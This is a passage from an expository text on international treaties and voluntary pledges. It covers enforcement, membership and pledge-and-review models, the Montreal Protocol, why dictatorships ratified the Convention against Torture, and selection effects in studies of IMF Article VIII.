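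GATT's earlier record is more mixed. Downs and colleagues themselves thought successive rounds of negotiation had done far more to reduce violations than the dispute panels had. But GATT's members did not have to rely on its formal procedures. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation without GATT's approval in half of the cases it took to GATT.

The WTO's stronger procedures also depended on its members' continued support. In December 2019, its appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that lost a case could then hold up the ruling by appealing, since the body could not hear the appeal.

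### Environmental agreements and oil tankers

Individual cases can be cherry-picked, so Downs and two colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration. Five had clauses too vague to classify, and ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts. The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and depth and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

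A correlation of 0.74 is strong, but Downs called the measure of depth "admittedly crude". It recorded how much members had changed their behaviour since signing, rather than how much the agreement required them to change it, so a demanding agreement that everyone ignored would have counted as shallow. It also counted changes that would have happened without the agreement. Governments that care a great deal about a problem may also both change their behaviour and accept penalties, which could produce a correlation even if the penalties had no effect.

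A better test would compare deep agreements with and without enforcement. Downs noted that few such pairs exist, because states usually attach penalties to deep agreements. The exceptions he found included a long series of ambitious but weakly enforced fishing agreements, which members often broke.

The case of oil tankers is closer to an experiment, because the same industry faced two different rules. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments agreed to require tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which kept it from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner required to install them did.

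Managerial scholars regarded this as one of their best cases because the new rule made compliance much easier to see. Downs and colleagues pointed out that it also made punishment much heavier. Port authorities could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day in port cost its operator about 20,000 dollars, far more than the typical fine. Because monitoring and punishment improved together, the case cannot show how much each contributed, but it does suggest that they work well in combination.

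### How many will join?

An actor can also avoid a demanding promise by never making it. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studied this problem separately from cheating by assuming that every country that signs a treaty complies with it, then asking how many would sign.

Suppose five mills share the lake. As in the original example, each mill that treats its waste spends 3 million dollars a year and provides a benefit worth 2 million to every mill, including itself, so each would make 7 million if all five treated. Mills that sign an agreement decide together whether to treat, and do so only if it pays them as a group. A mill treating alone would lose money. Two signatories that treated would make 1 million each, and neither would want to leave, because the other would then stop treating.

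A third mill would make 3 million as a member, but if it left, the other two would keep treating and it would make 4 million at their expense. The agreement therefore settles at two members, and the five mills together make 14 million instead of the 35 million they could have made.

If treatment costs 9 million instead, all five mills join. When all of them treat, each makes only 1 million, for a total of 5 million. If one left, the other four would lose money by continuing, so they would stop, and the mill that left would lose its 1 million. The agreement holds because it is worth so little to the members that they would abandon it if one left.

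Barrett found that, in general, the larger the total gains from full cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it through a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that no country gains by leaving or breaking. Such agreements therefore tend to have either a few members making large commitments or many members making small ones.

Barrett's result complicates the dispute between the two schools, because states that always kept their treaties might still need sanctions against countries that stayed out. Downs and colleagues may also have been wrong to blame weak cooperation on a failure to punish cheats, since free-riding by outsiders could be the greater obstacle. Barrett warned against applying his theory directly to firms, which can often make contracts that courts will enforce. But a voluntary pledge has no such contract behind it, and a competitor can decline to join as freely as a state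 can.

Other scholars had derived the trade-off between breadth and depth from the assumption that all members must follow the same policy. If eleven countries, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single limit, the result is the limit the sixth country prefers. If only the five most willing countries join, the result is the stricter limit that the third country prefers.

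Gilligan objected in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that many treaties let members set different levels. He modelled five countries negotiating over pollution. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth, which is more reluctant to cut, would emit 2, for a total of 6. The table compares a treaty that includes all five with one that leaves out the reluctant country.

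| Emissions under the treaty | All five join | Reluctant country left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other keen countries | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the reluctant country does not weaken the treaty. That country makes a smaller proportional cut than the others, but the three keen countries that did not propose the treaty accept deeper cuts in return. Gilligan concluded that the trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments arises where members need a single policy, as in a currency union, which has one money supply. GATT and the ozone treaty did not require a single policy, and many countries were invited to join both from the start.

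Gilligan's model does not solve Barrett's problem. It assumes that the treaty fails if any invited country refuses, so no country can stay out while the others go ahead. In the example, the reluctant country would be better off outside a treaty among the other four. Setting different levels for different members can keep a reluctant country from weakening everyone's terms, but it does not guarantee that the country will join.

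Once countries have joined, a large membership can support deeper cuts. In Harstad's model, a country that cheats causes the agreement to collapse and loses the benefit of the other members' efforts, and this loss grows with the number of members.

### Whether modest agreements deepen

A modest agreement may be worth signing because it can lead to deeper cooperation later. Scholars whom Downs calls transformationalists think that governments change their minds by taking part. Officials meet regularly, learn about the problem, and come to want more cooperation. On this view, an agreement should begin with soft obligations, admit nearly every country, and avoid penalties that would frighten countries away.

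Downs and his colleagues tested this with the same fifty environmental agreements. Fourteen had started soft, as transformationalists recommend. Seven had started with few members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other countries later. The typical soft agreement achieved significantly less than the typical strict one, even after the researchers allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent.

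This is a reason not to assume that soft agreements will deepen, but seven agreements are a small sample. Their founders may also have been unusually committed to solving the problem, in which case the agreements might have done well under softer rules too. Downs did not think starting small was always better. Starting small makes sense only if the smaller agreement brings substantial benefits without those left out.

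### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known agreement that began modestly and became much more demanding. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. According to Gilligan, when the protocol came into force in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption.

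In an early assessment in 1994, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the protocol had codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make. Barrett suggested in the same year that it might not have improved much on what countries would have done separately. Downs and colleagues cited both judgements as evidence that the protocol was shallow, and added that most of the cuts had come before ratification.

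The members of the Montreal Protocol soon tightened it. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen two years later, they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Later amendments added other chemicals, and in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but contribute to global warming.

Technology made this much easier. Downs reports that the big American producers responded quickly to the evidence against CFCs by developing substitutes. They then had a strong incentive to lobby for an international agreement to eliminate the old products, and the United States was able to lead the effort to strengthen the protocol. More generally, Downs and colleagues conceded that technology, prices, ideas and domestic political change had done more for international cooperation than all efforts at enforcement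 and dispute resolution combined.

The costs and benefits were also unusually favourable. According to Barrett, banning these chemicals was so beneficial relative to the cost that every industrialised country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. In his theory, the gains from cooperation were therefore small, even though the ban was extremely valuable, because rich countries did not need a treaty to make it worthwhile for them.

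The Montreal Protocol's members did need enforcement to deal with other countries. Poorer countries had less reason to give up cheap chemicals, and manufacturers could have moved production to countries outside the protocol. To address the first problem, the members agreed at their London meeting to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and these countries also had later deadlines. The managerial school recommends this kind of help because it enables countries to comply, but it also rewarded them for joining.

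The protocol addressed the second problem by restricting trade in the controlled substances between members and non-members. A country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free-riding and helping to enforce compliance among members. Members could carry out this threat without damaging the ozone layer, unlike a threat to resume polluting.

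The protocol also made it easier to deepen commitments. A large enough majority could tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered, so no single government could block stricter limits on CFCs. These changes bound every member without new ratification.

The Montreal Protocol therefore only partly supports the idea that soft agreements deepen. Its first targets were modest, but the original text already included trade restrictions, before the members agreed to phase anything out. The later targets were more ambitious, but it is uncertain how much further they went beyond what countries would have done without a treaty. As substitutes improved, rich countries would have used fewer CFCs anyway, so part of each new cut would have happened without the protocol. The protocol probably made more difference in poorer countries, where the fund and the trade restrictions changed governments' incentives.

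Delegates to a meeting of the Montreal Protocol's members proposed it as a model for the climate negotiations in Kyoto. Barrett found several similarities between the two agreements, but the Kyoto Protocol had no mechanism to deter countries from staying out, as the United States did.

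## Why actors sign promises that cost them little

Many promises are shallow because demanding agreements are hard to enforce. But even a shallow promise takes time to negotiate and report on, and the signer could have carried on as before, so signers must gain something by signing. Outsiders can rarely see what that is, and a signer may have several motives at once, but motives affect who signs, when, and with what wording.

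### Approval from people who see only the signature

A firm knows how well it controls its pollution, but its customers and investors often cannot tell. Economists call an action that reveals such hidden information a signal. An action can be a signal when it is easier for one type of actor than for another.

Suppose signing a pledge brings a firm approval worth 5 million dollars. Keeping the pledge costs a careful firm 2 million, because it already owns most of the equipment, and costs a careless firm 8 million. Only the careful firm signs, so anyone who sees the signature can tell the firm is careful without inspecting it. Now suppose negotiators dilute the pledge until keeping it costs the careful firm 1 million and the careless firm 3 million. Both firms now gain by signing, so the signature no longer shows whether a firm is careful.

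| | Careful firm's gain from signing | Careless firm's gain from signing | What outsiders learn from a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original pledge** | 5 − 2 = 3, so it signs | 5 − 8 = −3, so it stays out | The firm is careful |
| **Diluted pledge** | 5 − 1 = 4, so it signs | 5 − 3 = 2, so it signs | Nothing |

The careful firm also gains from diluting the pledge, as long as the public rewards a signature as much as before, so it has little reason to object. If the public understood the change, it would stop paying 5 million for a signature. The motive to dilute is therefore strongest when people notice that a firm has signed but don't read the pledge. The example also assumes that firms keep their pledges, since a careless firm that could break the original pledge unnoticed would sign that one too.

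The companies with climate targets for 2020 won approval for setting them and lost little when they missed them. Approval can still lead to improvement if the audience eventually learns the truth. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a monopolist whose customers cannot be sure how clean its products are. The monopolist may keep quality low if it deals with customers only once, but it can have reason to do better if it deals with them repeatedly and wants to build a reputation.

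But breaking a promise may damage only part of an actor's reputation. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, give the example of a trusted local teenager who botches a website. His neighbour will no longer let him teach her daughter programming, but will still let him look after the house. They argue that states similarly have several reputations, and that a breach damages trust only in agreements that have similar costs and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A government that breaks a minor environmental promise may therefore lose little standing as a military ally.

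If actors sign pledges to win approval, the signers are likely to include firms that sell to the public and firms trying to recover from a scandal. They are likely to sign when people are watching, such as at a summit, and the text is likely to have a memorable headline, with the exceptions further down.

### Heading off a law

A firm may also promise something now to avoid having to do more later. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) study a bargain between a regulator and a polluter who both know that the legislature may step in if they fail to agree.

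Suppose a law would require a mill to cut its discharge by 50 tonnes, at a cost of 10 million dollars a year. If the mill could choose its own methods, the same cut would cost 8 million, or 160,000 dollars a tonne. The law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so refusing to agree costs the mill an average of 4 million. A voluntary cut of 25 tonnes would also cost 4 million, so the mill will accept any target up to that. Waiting for the law would give the regulator an average cut of 20 tonnes, so it will want at least that much. They can settle anywhere between 20 and 25 tonnes, depending on who bargains better.

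| Chance that the law passes | Smallest cut the regulator will accept | Largest cut the mill will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| 40% | 20 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| 10% | 5 tonnes | 6.25 tonnes |
| 0% | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the results that Segerson and Miceli derived for a single firm. An agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and the cut is generally larger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement may achieve the best level for society. The mill will offer less as the threat of the law fades, and if the threat fades after the mill has signed, the mill loses its reason to keep the promise.

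When an industry has several firms, a pledge that prevents the law protects all of them, so each would like the others to make the cuts. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

Firms can also prevent a law without negotiating with anyone. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) bases its explanation on the time and money citizens must spend to campaign for a law. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 million dollars to the citizens near a factory, and a successful campaign would cost them 4 million, leaving them a gain of 6 million. If the factory voluntarily makes improvements worth slightly more than 6 million to them, the law would add less than 4 million, so they won't campaign. They are then slightly better off than if they had campaigned, and the factory avoids the cost of fully complying with the law. If campaigning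 would cost 8 million, improvements worth slightly more than 2 million are enough. Firms can therefore promise less when the public is badly organized and campaigning is more expensive.

Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their toxic releases more when the threat of regulation was greater. They used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy for that threat. This is reasonable evidence that outside pressure matters, but members of these groups are also customers and neighbours, so firms may have acted partly to win their approval.

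According to Böhringer and Rutherford, campaigns for voluntary climate agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. Governments went along because they feared that taxes or regulation would harm production and employment.

Regulators can also reward signers directly. Participants in Performance Track, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), could report less often and received more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits (Innes and Sam, 2008). A firm could want these benefits even if it expected no new law.

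But a firm that shows how much it can do may regret it if its effort fails to prevent a law, because the regulator then knows that the firm can comply easily and may demand more of it than of its competitors. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, conclude that this risk can make firms reluctant to reveal how green they are. Some careful firms may therefore stay out of a pledge that a simple signalling model predicts they would join.

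If firms sign pledges to head off a law, those with the most to lose from it will sign while it is under discussion. Their pledge will probably cover the same subjects as the bill but require somewhat less. If the bill fails, they should become less interested in renewing the pledge.

### Not being the one absentee

When 19 of 20 firms have signed a pledge, journalists will want to know what is wrong with the last one, though nobody would have asked about it when only 2 had signed. The diluted pledge in the signalling example also puts pressure on firms that refuse. Because even careless firms sign it, outsiders learn nothing from a signature, but they may suspect that a firm that refuses is worse than careless. Signing therefore protects a firm from suspicion, even though it earns the firm no admiration.

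Many governments have joined human rights treaties that they did not keep. By 2000 the average state had ratified 80 per cent of the available treaties, while 35 per cent of states had reportedly violated them, according to figures cited in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2011). In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, James Vreeland (2008) compares declaring oneself against torture to declaring oneself in favour of motherhood. Ratification figures alone cannot show that governments felt pressure to conform, because governments may have had other reasons to ratify. The pressure is easier to see where the parties depend on one another in other ways. Harstad notes that members of the European Union cannot easily stay out of a climate treaty that the other members join.

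If the organizers need everyone to sign, the most reluctant participant can also hold out for weaker terms. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled a regulator negotiating with several firms and found that the firm most opposed to environmental control essentially determined the outcome, a result called the "toughest firm principle". Gilligan's solution for treaties, giving members different targets, is unavailable when every signatory has to endorse the same paragraph.

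Actors with this motive are likely to sign late and in clusters, often just before a deadline or a ceremony. They are also likely to prefer wording that few could object to, such as a promise to act "where appropriate".

### Promising only what one is sure to meet

An actor may be sincere about a goal and still promise much less than it hopes to achieve. Suppose mill A expects to cut its discharge by 30 tonnes over ten years. It may cut only 10 if its new equipment works poorly, or as much as 50 if everything goes well. If missing a target would embarrass the mill and beating one would bring it little credit, it will promise 10. On average it will then exceed its target by 20 tonnes, even if the promise had no effect on its plans.

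This caution depends on somebody noticing a failure. A company that expects to drop an awkward target quietly, as many did in 2020, takes little risk by promising more than it is likely to deliver.

The first pledges under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, contain many safeguards against uncertainty. Under the treaty, each country makes a "nationally determined" contribution that it "intends to achieve" but is not obliged to achieve. Harstad (2020) reports in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* that Australia and the United States each pledged emissions cuts of 26 to 28 per cent, and Russia 25 to 30 per cent. Countries also chose their own base years. Several developing countries promised to limit emissions per unit of economic output, so faster growth would allow them to emit more, and some made their pledges conditional on receiving money. Every five years, the countries review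 their pledges and make new ones.

Harstad calls this procedure pledge-and-review bargaining. In his account of the Kyoto Protocol, governments put pressure on one another and traded concessions, so each target reflected the interests of all of them. Under the Paris procedure, each government proposes its own contribution, but it may offer slightly more than it would alone to reduce the risk that the others reject the package. Uncertainty about other countries therefore raises pledges in his model, whereas mill A promises less because it is unsure of its own costs.

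Harstad distinguishes full bargaining from pledge-and-review by the weight, w, that a country gives the other members' interests relative to its own when it sets its pledge. The weight is 1 in full bargaining and lower under pledge-and-review. In a simple version of the model, with convenient units, each unit a member contributes beyond what it would have done anyway is worth 1 to every other member, and the cost to the contributor is half the square of its contribution. Each of the m members then contributes w × (m − 1).

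A country that leaves saves the cost of its own contribution, but the remaining members also contribute less because they no longer take its interests into account. With full bargaining and four members, each contributes 3 units at a cost of 4.5. If one leaves, it saves 4.5 and loses only 3, because the other three each reduce their contributions from 3 units to 2, so it is better off outside. When w is 0.5, each of the four contributes 1.5 units at a cost of about 1.1. A country that leaves would lose 1.5, so it stays. In general, countries are willing to remain as long as the number of members, m, is no more than 1 + 2/w.

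| Weight on other members' interests | Largest stable membership | Contribution per member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 |

Modest pledges can sometimes achieve more than ambitious ones because they attract more members. If the group stayed at three, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.5 would halve the total from 6 to 3. But the lower weight attracts two more members, and each of the five has more partners to consider, so the total rises to 10.

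The advantage disappears if there are no more countries to attract. If only five countries matter, reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers total contributions from 10 units to 5. The advantage also disappears if countries would have joined anyway. Nine countries certain to take part would contribute 72 units with full bargaining, but 18 with a weight of 0.25. Harstad therefore favours pledge-and-review only where many countries could be won over and few would join whatever the procedure. He thinks this describes the 2010s better than the 1990s, since emerging economies had become important and some of Kyoto's members no longer wanted to continue.

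Eichner and Schopf (2021) used a similar approach in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, but found that in a large set of economies the Kyoto procedure is better for everyone, even though fewer countries join. Harstad points out that Kyoto and Paris provide only two observations. The models show that modest pledges can raise participation enough to be worthwhile, but not that this happened in Paris.

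Actors that promise little because they are unsure what they can achieve can be expected to make firmer promises about actions they control, such as installing a filter, than about results that depend on prices or technology. They can also be expected to raise their targets as they learn more. A signer that keeps its targets easy after the uncertainty is resolved probably has another motive.

### Definitions, information and a text to cite

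Some agreements are useful even though they demand little. If two mills measure their discharge differently, neither can learn much from the other's figures. Agreeing on one method requires little of them, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Firms can also learn by taking part. Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* lists among the benefits the chance to develop environmental skills before competitors do.

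Once governments agree on a text, others can use it. The United Nations Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, defines torture and requires its parties to make it a crime. According to Vreeland, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway later based her coding of how much torture governments practised on the convention's requirements.

People inside a government can use the text as well. An official who already wants to retrain the police has a stronger case if the government has signed a treaty that requires it, but may still lack the power to win the argument. Egypt told the convention's monitoring committee in 1989 that its police colleges taught the convention and that the media were paying a good deal of attention to the crime of torture. In Vreeland's data, however, torture was common in Egypt from 1988 to 1994.

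Actors who want these benefits should join early, while they can still influence the definitions. They should care more about precise terms, regular reports and meetings than about a striking target, since a target with no agreed way to measure it does not suit this purpose.

### Why governments that tortured joined the Convention against Torture

Dictatorships that practised torture were more likely to ratify the convention against torture than dictatorships that did not. If governments signed only promises that required little change from them, the opposite would be true, as it broadly is among democracies. On one of Vreeland's two measures, none of the dictatorships without torture ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent.

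One explanation is that signing had almost no consequences for them. The monitoring committee can consider complaints from other governments (Article 21) or from individuals (Article 22) only if the accused country has separately accepted the relevant article. Of the 122 dictatorships that Vreeland observed from 1984 to 1996, 46 signed the convention and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted both articles, so the rest avoided at least part of this scrutiny.

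But 74 of the 129 authoritarian regimes that Hollyer and Rosendorff counted between 1985 and 1996 never signed. If signing had brought approval and had no drawbacks, nearly all of them should have done so. Hollyer and Rosendorff also cite research that found no evidence that the US State Department even praised governments that signed. Foreign approval and the fear of standing out are therefore unlikely to be the main reasons for signing. Vreeland, like Hollyer and Rosendorff, looked instead at politics inside the dictatorships.

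Vreeland argues that dictatorships with several legal parties torture more than other dictatorships and are also more likely to sign the UN Convention against Torture. Where a single party rules through fear, few people dare to oppose it, so the regime has less need to use torture. Where other parties are legal, people test the limits of permitted dissent, and the regime tortures some of those who go too far. The parties also press for concessions, and signing a treaty is an easy one to make. A ruler without legal opponents gains nothing from signing and may look weak. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet signed the convention in 1987, the year he legalized opposition parties. Benin legalized parties in 1990 and joined in 1992, and Burundi legalized them in 1992 and joined in 1993.

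Hollyer and Rosendorff ask why opposition parties would want a treaty that did not constrain the government. They also question Vreeland's statistics, because the link between torture and signing loses statistical significance only when he controls for many other factors along with opposition parties. Even then, its estimated size does not fall significantly.

Their own explanation is that the signature is a threat to the ruler's opponents. The convention exposes a ruler who tortures to prosecution or extradition, but in practice only after he has lost power. Signing therefore carries little risk for a ruler who is confident of staying in power, and by signing he shows his opponents that he will do whatever is necessary to stay.

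Suppose that intimidating the opposition by signing is worth 3 to any ruler, and that signing adds a penalty of 10 if he falls. A determined ruler with a 10 per cent chance of falling faces an expected penalty of 1, so he signs. A weaker ruler with a 50 per cent chance faces an expected penalty of 5, so he does not. If the penalty were only 4, the expected penalties would be 0.4 and 2, and both would sign. If it were 40, neither would. As with the careful and careless firms, the signature is informative only if one type gains by signing and the other does not, but here the type that signs is the one more likely to break the promise.

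The penalty is real. In 1998 British authorities arrested Pinochet at Spain's request, and Britain's highest court ruled that he could be extradited for offences committed after Britain ratified the convention in 1988. His case fits the rest of the theory less well, because he lost power only three years after signing.

Hollyer and Rosendorff found that authoritarian governments that signed stayed in power longer than similar ones that did not. They also found some evidence that opposition activity declined after signing. Both findings support their theory but do not rule out Vreeland's, because parties that have won a concession may also oppose the government less and help it survive. The timing in countries such as Benin supports Vreeland's explanation, although a government that legalizes parties is usually changing many other things at the same time. The two explanations may apply to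 different regimes.

*Divergent Incentives for Dictators* argues that opposition parties give a dictator a reason to join a treaty, while effective domestic courts make him hesitate because judges may later enforce it. This suggests that a government facing organized opponents and weak courts is especially likely to sign a promise it will not keep.

### Which motives allow good faith

An actor signs in good faith if it intends to keep the promise and does not count on others to misunderstand it. A firm that wants common definitions easily meets this standard. So does a firm that promises only what it is sure to deliver, as long as it doesn't present the target as difficult. A firm that joins late and reluctantly can also be sincere, since people often keep promises they made under social pressure.

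An actor can seek approval in good faith if the audience gets what it thinks it is getting. The careless firm that signs the diluted pledge may keep every word of it and be honest about its compliance. But it misleads people about how much it has promised, because it benefits from their belief that only careful firms sign.

A promise made to head off a law is harder to judge. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the mill openly offers a cheaper way to reduce pollution, and both sides can be better off. The mill acts in bad faith if it plans to stop reducing pollution once the legislature loses interest. Hollyer and Rosendorff's determined ruler is the clearest case of bad faith, because he signs to show he is willing to break the promise.

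Actors who sign a pledge sincerely may not stay committed to it. A mill's managers may intend to cut 25 tonnes when they sign, but the mill will review its budget the year after the bill fails, perhaps under a new manager who took no part in the negotiations.

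## Whether signing changes behaviour

Actors choose whether to sign a pledge, so signatories usually differ from non-signatories even before the pledge has any effect. Suppose a hundred firms each discharge 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Fifty have already ordered equipment that will cut their discharge by 10 per cent, and the other fifty plan no change. An industry association then offers a pledge to cut discharges by 10 per cent. The fifty firms with equipment on order sign because they will meet the target anyway, and the rest don't sign. A year later, the signatories discharge 90 tonnes each and the others still discharge 100, but the pledge caused none of the difference.

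A *selection effect* is a difference between signatories and others that existed before signing but that people mistake for a result of it. It can make a useful pledge look harmful. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein imagines a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy don't, so even if the drug works, those who took it may still be less healthy than those who didn't. A pledge that mainly attracts heavy polluters can look bad for the same reason.

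Medical researchers avoid the problem by deciding at random who gets a drug. Nobody assigns treaties or pledges at random, so those who study them have to rely on statistical substitutes.

### What the substitutes can and cannot remove

In matching, researchers pair each signatory with a non-signatory that resembles it in size, products, past pollution and anything else they can measure. If large firms sign more often and also pollute less, comparing large firms only with large firms removes that source of error. But matching can't correct for differences that researchers have no data on. If the orders for new equipment are confidential, the hundred firms in the example look alike, and researchers using matching would still attribute the full 10 points to the pledge.

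Researchers can also compare changes instead of levels. They measure how much the signatories changed after signing and subtract the change among non-signatories over the same period. This removes any difference that stays constant, such as an older factory design, and any shock that affects both groups equally, such as a recession. In the example, it gives (90 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −10 tonnes, which is wrong again because the two groups started at the same level but were about to diverge. Researchers can sometimes see in data from earlier years that signatories were already improving faster, but not if the improvement happened to begin when they signed.

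Selection models try to correct for hidden differences between firms by estimating the decision to sign and the later behaviour together. Some firms sign even though their measured traits made this unlikely. If these firms also pollute less than expected, researchers infer that something unmeasured, perhaps a determined manager, influenced both, and they adjust the estimated effect of signing.

The adjustment depends on assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed, and nobody can check those assumptions directly. It is more reliable if the researchers can find an *instrument*, something that affects whether a firm signs but has no other connection with its pollution. If the association had invited firms by lottery, the invitation would be a good instrument, but real instruments rarely meet this condition so well.

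These methods also usually assume that a pledge does not affect non-signatories. If it embarrasses them into cutting their pollution too, the gap between the groups narrows, and the pledge looks less effective than it was.

### Does Article VIII constrain governments?

The best-known dispute over selection concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promises not to restrict current payments, such as those for imports or interest on foreign loans. The authorities must let residents obtain the foreign currency to make these payments. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to ration it.

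IMF members can postpone accepting the article for as long as they like, but once they accept, it is legally binding and they cannot withdraw. According to *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000), a member had only about an even chance of accepting within 31 years of joining. Acceptance brings no direct reward, and the IMF has rarely punished breaches.

Simmons studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 and found that governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other governments. Much of this gap could reflect economic circumstances, so Simmons controlled for economic growth, currency reserves, the balance of payments, volatile trade prices, IMF loans and the time since a country's last restrictions. For otherwise similar countries, the estimated probability of restricting payments was 87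 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it.

The effect of signing was largest, about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last restricted payments. For countries that had gone five years without restrictions, it was only about 2 points, because few of them restricted payments whether they had signed or not. Simmons argued that signing raised investors' expectations, so a government that broke its promise would damage its reputation. She acknowledged in a footnote that she had not modelled which countries chose to sign Article VIII.

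Von Stein argued that this omission mattered because of how the IMF recruits signatories. Its staff first encourage a government to remove its restrictions on payments and usually urge it to accept Article VIII only afterwards. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signing. Countries within four years of signing behaved much like those that had already signed. Even before that drop, future signatories were less likely to restrict payments than countries that never signed.

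Von Stein's selection model allowed for unmeasured influences such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. It indicated that the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After correcting for this, she found that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens for countries already inclined to comply. If so, a signature can still give investors useful information, because countries unwilling to liberalize find it hard to qualify.

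Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government may sign because it expects to comply, then face an unexpected crisis and keep its promise only because it has signed. They also argued that improvements before signing may be part of the treaty's effect, if governments make them to qualify or to be sure they can comply.

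Von Stein considered this possibility but doubted it. She argued that governments trying to build a good reputation as signatories would be unlikely to let their behaviour slip soon after signing, as some did. But her argument does not rule out that an entry requirement led some governments to improve just long enough to qualify, even if the promise they then made had no effect on them.

Simmons and Hopkins also said that von Stein's model could not be estimated properly. It included a variable marking the years after a country signed, which identified those observations as signatories with certainty. When they reran the model without the correction for selection, the effect for the countries with the most recent restrictions was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 with the correction. For the next group, the figures were 16.4 and 12.9. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the difference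 between the two studies.

Most of the difference came from other choices, especially how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. This weakens both von Stein's explanation and the original estimate of 27 points. Simmons and Hopkins reported that Simmons would have found an effect of about 12 points for some countries if she had handled time as von Stein did.

The researchers then took the 66 countries that had signed after at least four years of data and tried to match each with a similar six-year period in which a country had not signed. The two members of each pair had restricted payments equally often in the four years before the real or hypothetical signing. They were also similar in openness to foreign capital and GATT membership, two rough indicators of political will. Depending on how the researchers filled in missing data, they found good matches for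 between 42 and 47 of the 66.

| Study | Method | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for measured differences | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
| von Stein | Selection model | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

The matching estimate for the year after signing has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The interval for the year of signing includes zero. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledged that matching assumes no important unmeasured differences, and whether such differences existed was the point in dispute.

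The matched countries were also unusual in that many had not lifted their restrictions well before signing. In one matched sample, 66 per cent of the signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed. Since the IMF generally did not let countries sign with restrictions in place, part of the estimated effect may come from that entry requirement or from a decision to liberalize that also led to signing.

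The evidence for screening is therefore strong. Signing probably also helped some governments resist new restrictions in the first years after they lifted the old ones, but the estimated size of that effect depends heavily on the method. None of these studies found much effect among countries that had avoided restrictions for many years.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provides a test of a pledge without the force of a treaty. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a company could suffer for a competitor's accident. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care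 and required all its members to take part.

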